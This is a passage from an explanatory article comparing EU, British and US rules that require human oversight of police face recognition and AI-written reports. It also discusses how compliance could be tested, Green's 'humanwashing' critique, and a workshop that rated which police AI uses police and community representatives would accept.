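Successful checks are even harder to find, since a detective who rejects every face on a candidate list leaves nothing for a reporter to investigate. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps became public only because Fargo brought charges. Corroboration can also make a match much more useful. The Post notes that the investigation of the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, which led to more than 1,200 convictions, used face recognition alongside phone location data and social media posts.

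A police force could reveal both kinds of case by publishing how many searches it ran, how many produced a lead, how many leads officers rejected, and what happened to the rest. Fargo's new policy requires a monthly review of searches and case outcomes, which would provide much of this information. The policy does not require officers to record why they rejected a lead, or the department to publish the totals.

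## Rules that require human oversight of police AI

Fargo's police department wrote its own face recognition policy and can change it at any time. Legislation is harder to change, and several laws now require a person to check what police AI produces. A law can improve that check if it affects what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, or what happens if they don't look. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, whose oversight duties will not apply to police systems until December 2027.

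### The EU AI Act

The Act classes many police uses of AI as high-risk, including searches that identify people by their faces. The main rule on oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

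Knowing that a system makes mistakes may not help people oversee it much. In the face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, participants knew how often the system was wrong, but some still changed their correct answers to match its incorrect ones.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police forces themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time for a check and leaves forces free to organise their own staff. A regulator might decide that one officer facing hundreds of alerts per shift lacked the necessary support, but the Act gives no numerical standard for judging this.

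For face recognition and other biometric identification, Article 14 adds a stricter rule that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

Even without an exemption, the second check could be weak. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who check the match, according to Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that publishes the text. A detective could therefore run the search and approve the match, then ask a colleague to confirm it. The word "separately" may imply that the colleague should decide alone, but the article does not require hiding the detective's answer. A colleague who knows that answer will probably catch fewer errors.

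Article 26 also requires a judge or similar authority to approve some searches of recorded footage within 48 hours. This rule covers searches for a known suspect or convict, but not the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The searches that led police to Christopher Gatlin and Angela Lipps were first identifications, so the rule would probably not have required approval for either.

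Police also may not make a decision that has harmful legal effects on someone "based solely on" the output of such a search. That would rule out an automatic arrest, but a detective who glances at the match and agrees with it could argue that the decision was not based solely on the software.

### Records and penalties under the Act

The Act's requirements for records are stronger. For biometric systems, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the times of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include how long the verifiers looked or what they decided, so a force could keep the minimum log and still be unable to calculate its override rate. If a country exempts its police from the two-person check, the logs may not name any verifiers either.

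Forces must keep the logs for at least six months. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, so a log kept for the minimum period could have been deleted long before his case ended. Police must also document each search of recorded footage in the case file, which should last longer than the logs.

Regulators can ask to see these files, and they receive annual reports on the searches, in both cases without sensitive operational data. Article 26 does not require police to publish them. The 2026 amendments also let bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the regulator, so an equality body, for example, can use them to investigate complaints of bias.

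The consequences of ignoring the rules depend on the country. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. A state could choose not to fine its police at all, but it would still need some effective penalty.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make systems already in use before the 2027 date comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before these duties apply.

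Since February 2025, the Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

### Britain

Britain has no specific law on police face recognition. According to the UK government's *Options assessment*, the Court of Appeal found a legal basis for it in the 2020 *Bridges* case, in the combination of the police's common law powers with existing legislation and codes. The court still ruled against South Wales Police because their policy left individual officers too much choice over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras.

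The Metropolitan Police had more success with a revised policy. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the High Court dismissed a challenge to it in April 2026, finding that the policy constrained officers enough. The ruling concerned what the policy permits, so it is not evidence of how carefully officers compare faces after an alert.

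A month earlier, Essex Police had paused live face recognition after a study they commissioned found that it performed differently for Black people. At a setting that avoided misidentifying Black people, the system more often missed wanted people who were not Black. An officer checking alerts could not have discovered this, because the system produces no alert when it misses someone. Finding the problem required a separate test of the system's overall performance.

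On November 4, 2026, the government announced legislation on police technology. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the law will require face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Police technologies will need independent testing for bias, and a statutory code will set standards for all forces. A new watchdog will monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

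The UK government's proposals still lack most of the details that would determine how well officers check matches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls its proposals "high-level". EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to use the Police Reform Bill, and that the existing biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

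### California, Utah and Detroit

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the state laws on AI-written police reports are much narrower. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires such reports to carry a notice that they contain AI-generated text. The author must also certify having checked the report for accuracy.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, likewise requires a notice and a signature. Departments must also name the program, keep its first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and maintain an audit trail that identifies both the officer and any recording the software used.

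The signature probably adds little, since officers using Draft One already had to confirm that their reports were accurate. Keeping the draft is more useful because it lets a department measure how many of the software's errors its officers catch, though the law does not require departments to measure this.

Detroit's rules come from its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence before they can put the person in a line-up. Under this rule, the St. Louis detectives could not have shown Gatlin's photograph to the injured guard, since they had nothing against him except the match. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.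 A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit's rule requires a different kind of evidence besides the face match. That evidence could expose a mistake even if the two faces look identical, so the rule doesn't depend on a detective being good at comparing faces. The detective still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and one who is sure of the match may accept weak evidence.

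### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on the same points. Utah's and California's rules cover only police reports, while the others cover face recognition, and the EU's also covers much else.

| Rule | Who checks | Information and time | Who keeps the records | Who outside can see them | If police skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained staff, with two people for biometric matches unless exempt | Output they can interpret, no minimum time | The force, for at least six months | Regulators, on request | Each country sets the penalties |
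| Britain now | Officers, under force policy | Up to the force | The force | Data protection regulator and courts | Possible legal challenge |
| Britain's planned law | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | New watchdog | Injunction in extreme cases |
| Utah | The report's author | No minimum time | No duty to keep the AI draft | No special access | No specific penalty |
| California | The officer who signs | No minimum time | The department, for as long as the report | Courts and defence lawyers who obtain them | No specific penalty |
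| Detroit | Detectives seeking a line-up or warrant | Evidence independent of the match | The department | The court, in a dispute | Enforcement by the court |

None of the rules in force sets a minimum time for a check, although the time spent affects every later step. This is partly understandable, because a fixed minimum would be too long for an obvious mismatch and too short for a close lookalike. A rule could instead limit how many outputs one person may check per shift, or require forces to record how long each check takes and investigate the shortest ones.

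Most of the rules also leave the records with the police. As with body camera footage, an outsider may need to know that a record exists before asking for it. For example, a defendant whose case file never mentions face recognition has little reason to request the search log.

### Whether police follow the rules

Much less is known about compliance with these rules than about what they require. The EU's oversight duties do not yet apply, so nobody can have measured compliance with them. There seem to be no published figures on how often officers in Utah or California disclose AI-written reports, or how many errors they correct before signing.

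The existing evidence is discouraging. The Washington Post's investigation found American departments breaking their own rules on independent evidence. In Britain, a national standard asks public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. The standard is compulsory for central government departments but voluntary for police, and Jorgensen and colleagues report that police had published only two records under it by 2025.

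Even a willing regulator would have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that a force has named and trained its reviewers, but would need to test those reviewers on cases with known answers to find out whether they catch errors.

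A convincing test would need many such cases. Suppose reviewers pass if they catch at least 70% of planted errors. A reviewer who typically catches 60% would pass a test with 20 errors about a quarter of the time. With 100 errors, they would pass about one time in 40.

But errors are rare in practice. In the Metropolitan Police's live system, one of every 208 alerts was recently false, so a test with 100 errors at that rate would need about 20,800 alerts, or ten years' worth. Testers would have to make errors much more common, which would make them easier to notice. A good score would therefore show that reviewers can recognise errors, but not that they stay alert on an ordinary shift.

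### Green's argument and "humanwashing"

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, argues that oversight requirements can do harm even when officials follow them. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* points out that these policies assume people can judge an algorithm's output. Experiments suggest that they often can't. The requirement therefore prevents few errors, but it reassures the public and makes agencies more willing to adopt a flawed system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green as saying that such policies also let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm.

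Whether a human oversight requirement does harm overall depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a face recognition system would lead to 100 wrongful stops a year, and a human check prevents 40 of them. If the police would have used the system anyway, requiring the check reduces wrongful stops from 100 to 60. If they would not have used the system without the requirement, it increases wrongful stops from zero to 60.

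It is hard to know which case is more common. Police departments had many other reasons to want face recognition, and many adopted it before any law required oversight. But officials use the human check to reassure people. In the Home Office's announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, cites "a real police officer making the final decision" as one reason for his confidence in live face recognition. The announcement gives no figures on how often those officers reject a wrong match.

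Wilson and colleagues call this sort of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, the loop is real because sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back to the machine. Software that recommends decisions about people often has no such return path. The phrase can also mean just keeping someone informed, which is very different from giving them control. The principal in Baltimore County, who reported a gun alert that safety staff had already cancelled, was in the loop only in this weaker sense.

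Wilson and colleagues note that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can avoid the duties that come with these rights by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. The AI Act's limit on decisions based "solely" on a face search could fail in the same way.

They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies as evidence that people add less than expected. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creative tasks. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person, and improve it when the person was better.

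Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, and the accuracy of the people using it rises from 82% to 90%. They are now less accurate than the AI, but their decisions are still better than before. Wilson and colleagues are more convincing when they advise anyone who hears that a system has a human in the loop to ask what effect that person has and what evidence there is for it.

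### What a named decision-maker can still do

A human reviewer can be useful even if he catches few errors and is no better than the algorithm at comparing faces. Someone wrongly arrested can ask a named detective in court why he trusted the match, and a supervisor can discipline that detective. The detective can drop the case when new evidence appears, as the detective in Fargo eventually agreed to do in Lipps's case. He can also weigh facts that the software never had.

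Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the third, the person and system together outperform either alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues mostly provides evidence about the third level. A police force may need only the second, especially if it cares more about avoiding wrongful arrests than about losing leads. Baltimore County's reviewers reached the second level when they cancelled the false gun alert.

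But Gaube and colleagues also accept much of Green's criticism. They acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that poor design can leave people responsible for harm they have no real ability to prevent. Naming an officer who had ten seconds and a blurry photograph gives a victim someone to blame, but that officer may not be the person most at fault, so the log would also need to show who set the time limit and who bought the system.

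Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review. This is compatible with the case for better-designed oversight, since a good design should be able to pass such a test. The main disagreement is that, until the evidence exists, Green would delay the system, while the rules described here mostly allow police to use it with a human check of unknown quality.

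Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules like Utah's, which rely on an officer noticing errors in a text he has strong reasons to accept. It applies less strongly to Detroit's rule, which requires detectives to find more evidence instead of just looking more closely at the same photographs.

### Which uses police and community representatives would accept

Public review requires someone to decide which uses are worth the risk. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this at a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. Participants considered 13 uses of police AI, focusing on racial bias, in six mixed groups that were reshuffled at lunchtime. Groups could rate each use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or unacceptable. Not every group rated every use.

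| Use of AI | Groups rating it low risk | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live face recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Participants rejected only one of the three uses outright, although the paper describes them as rejecting all three. All four groups that gave a rating considered predicting reoffending unacceptable. The groups were split on the other two uses, and a majority accepted victim prediction with checks.

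Participants rated live face recognition better than its reputation might suggest, but they wanted police to use it only for serious crimes and to disclose who was on the watch list and how the system performed. They also rated automated review of body camera footage for misconduct fairly well, with four groups calling it medium risk and one putting it between low and medium. But they questioned how much it would find, because officers can leave their cameras off, and worried that supervisors without time to watch the footage would rely too heavily on the software.

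Participants strongly preferred tools that inform an officer's judgement over tools that might replace it, but they did not consider a human check sufficient on its own. When discussing recruitment software, they complained that people propose such checks without explaining how they would work. On transcription, one group asked, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" This is a problem for any rule that requires careful review, because police often buy AI to save the time that such a review would take.

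The ratings are a poor guide to public opinion. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial inequality, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. The groups gave joint ratings, so the results cannot show whether police and community representatives disagreed. All groups considered the uses in the same order, and one researcher was a contractor for the Metropolitan Police. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that citing the study as evidence of community support for any technology would be a misuse of it.
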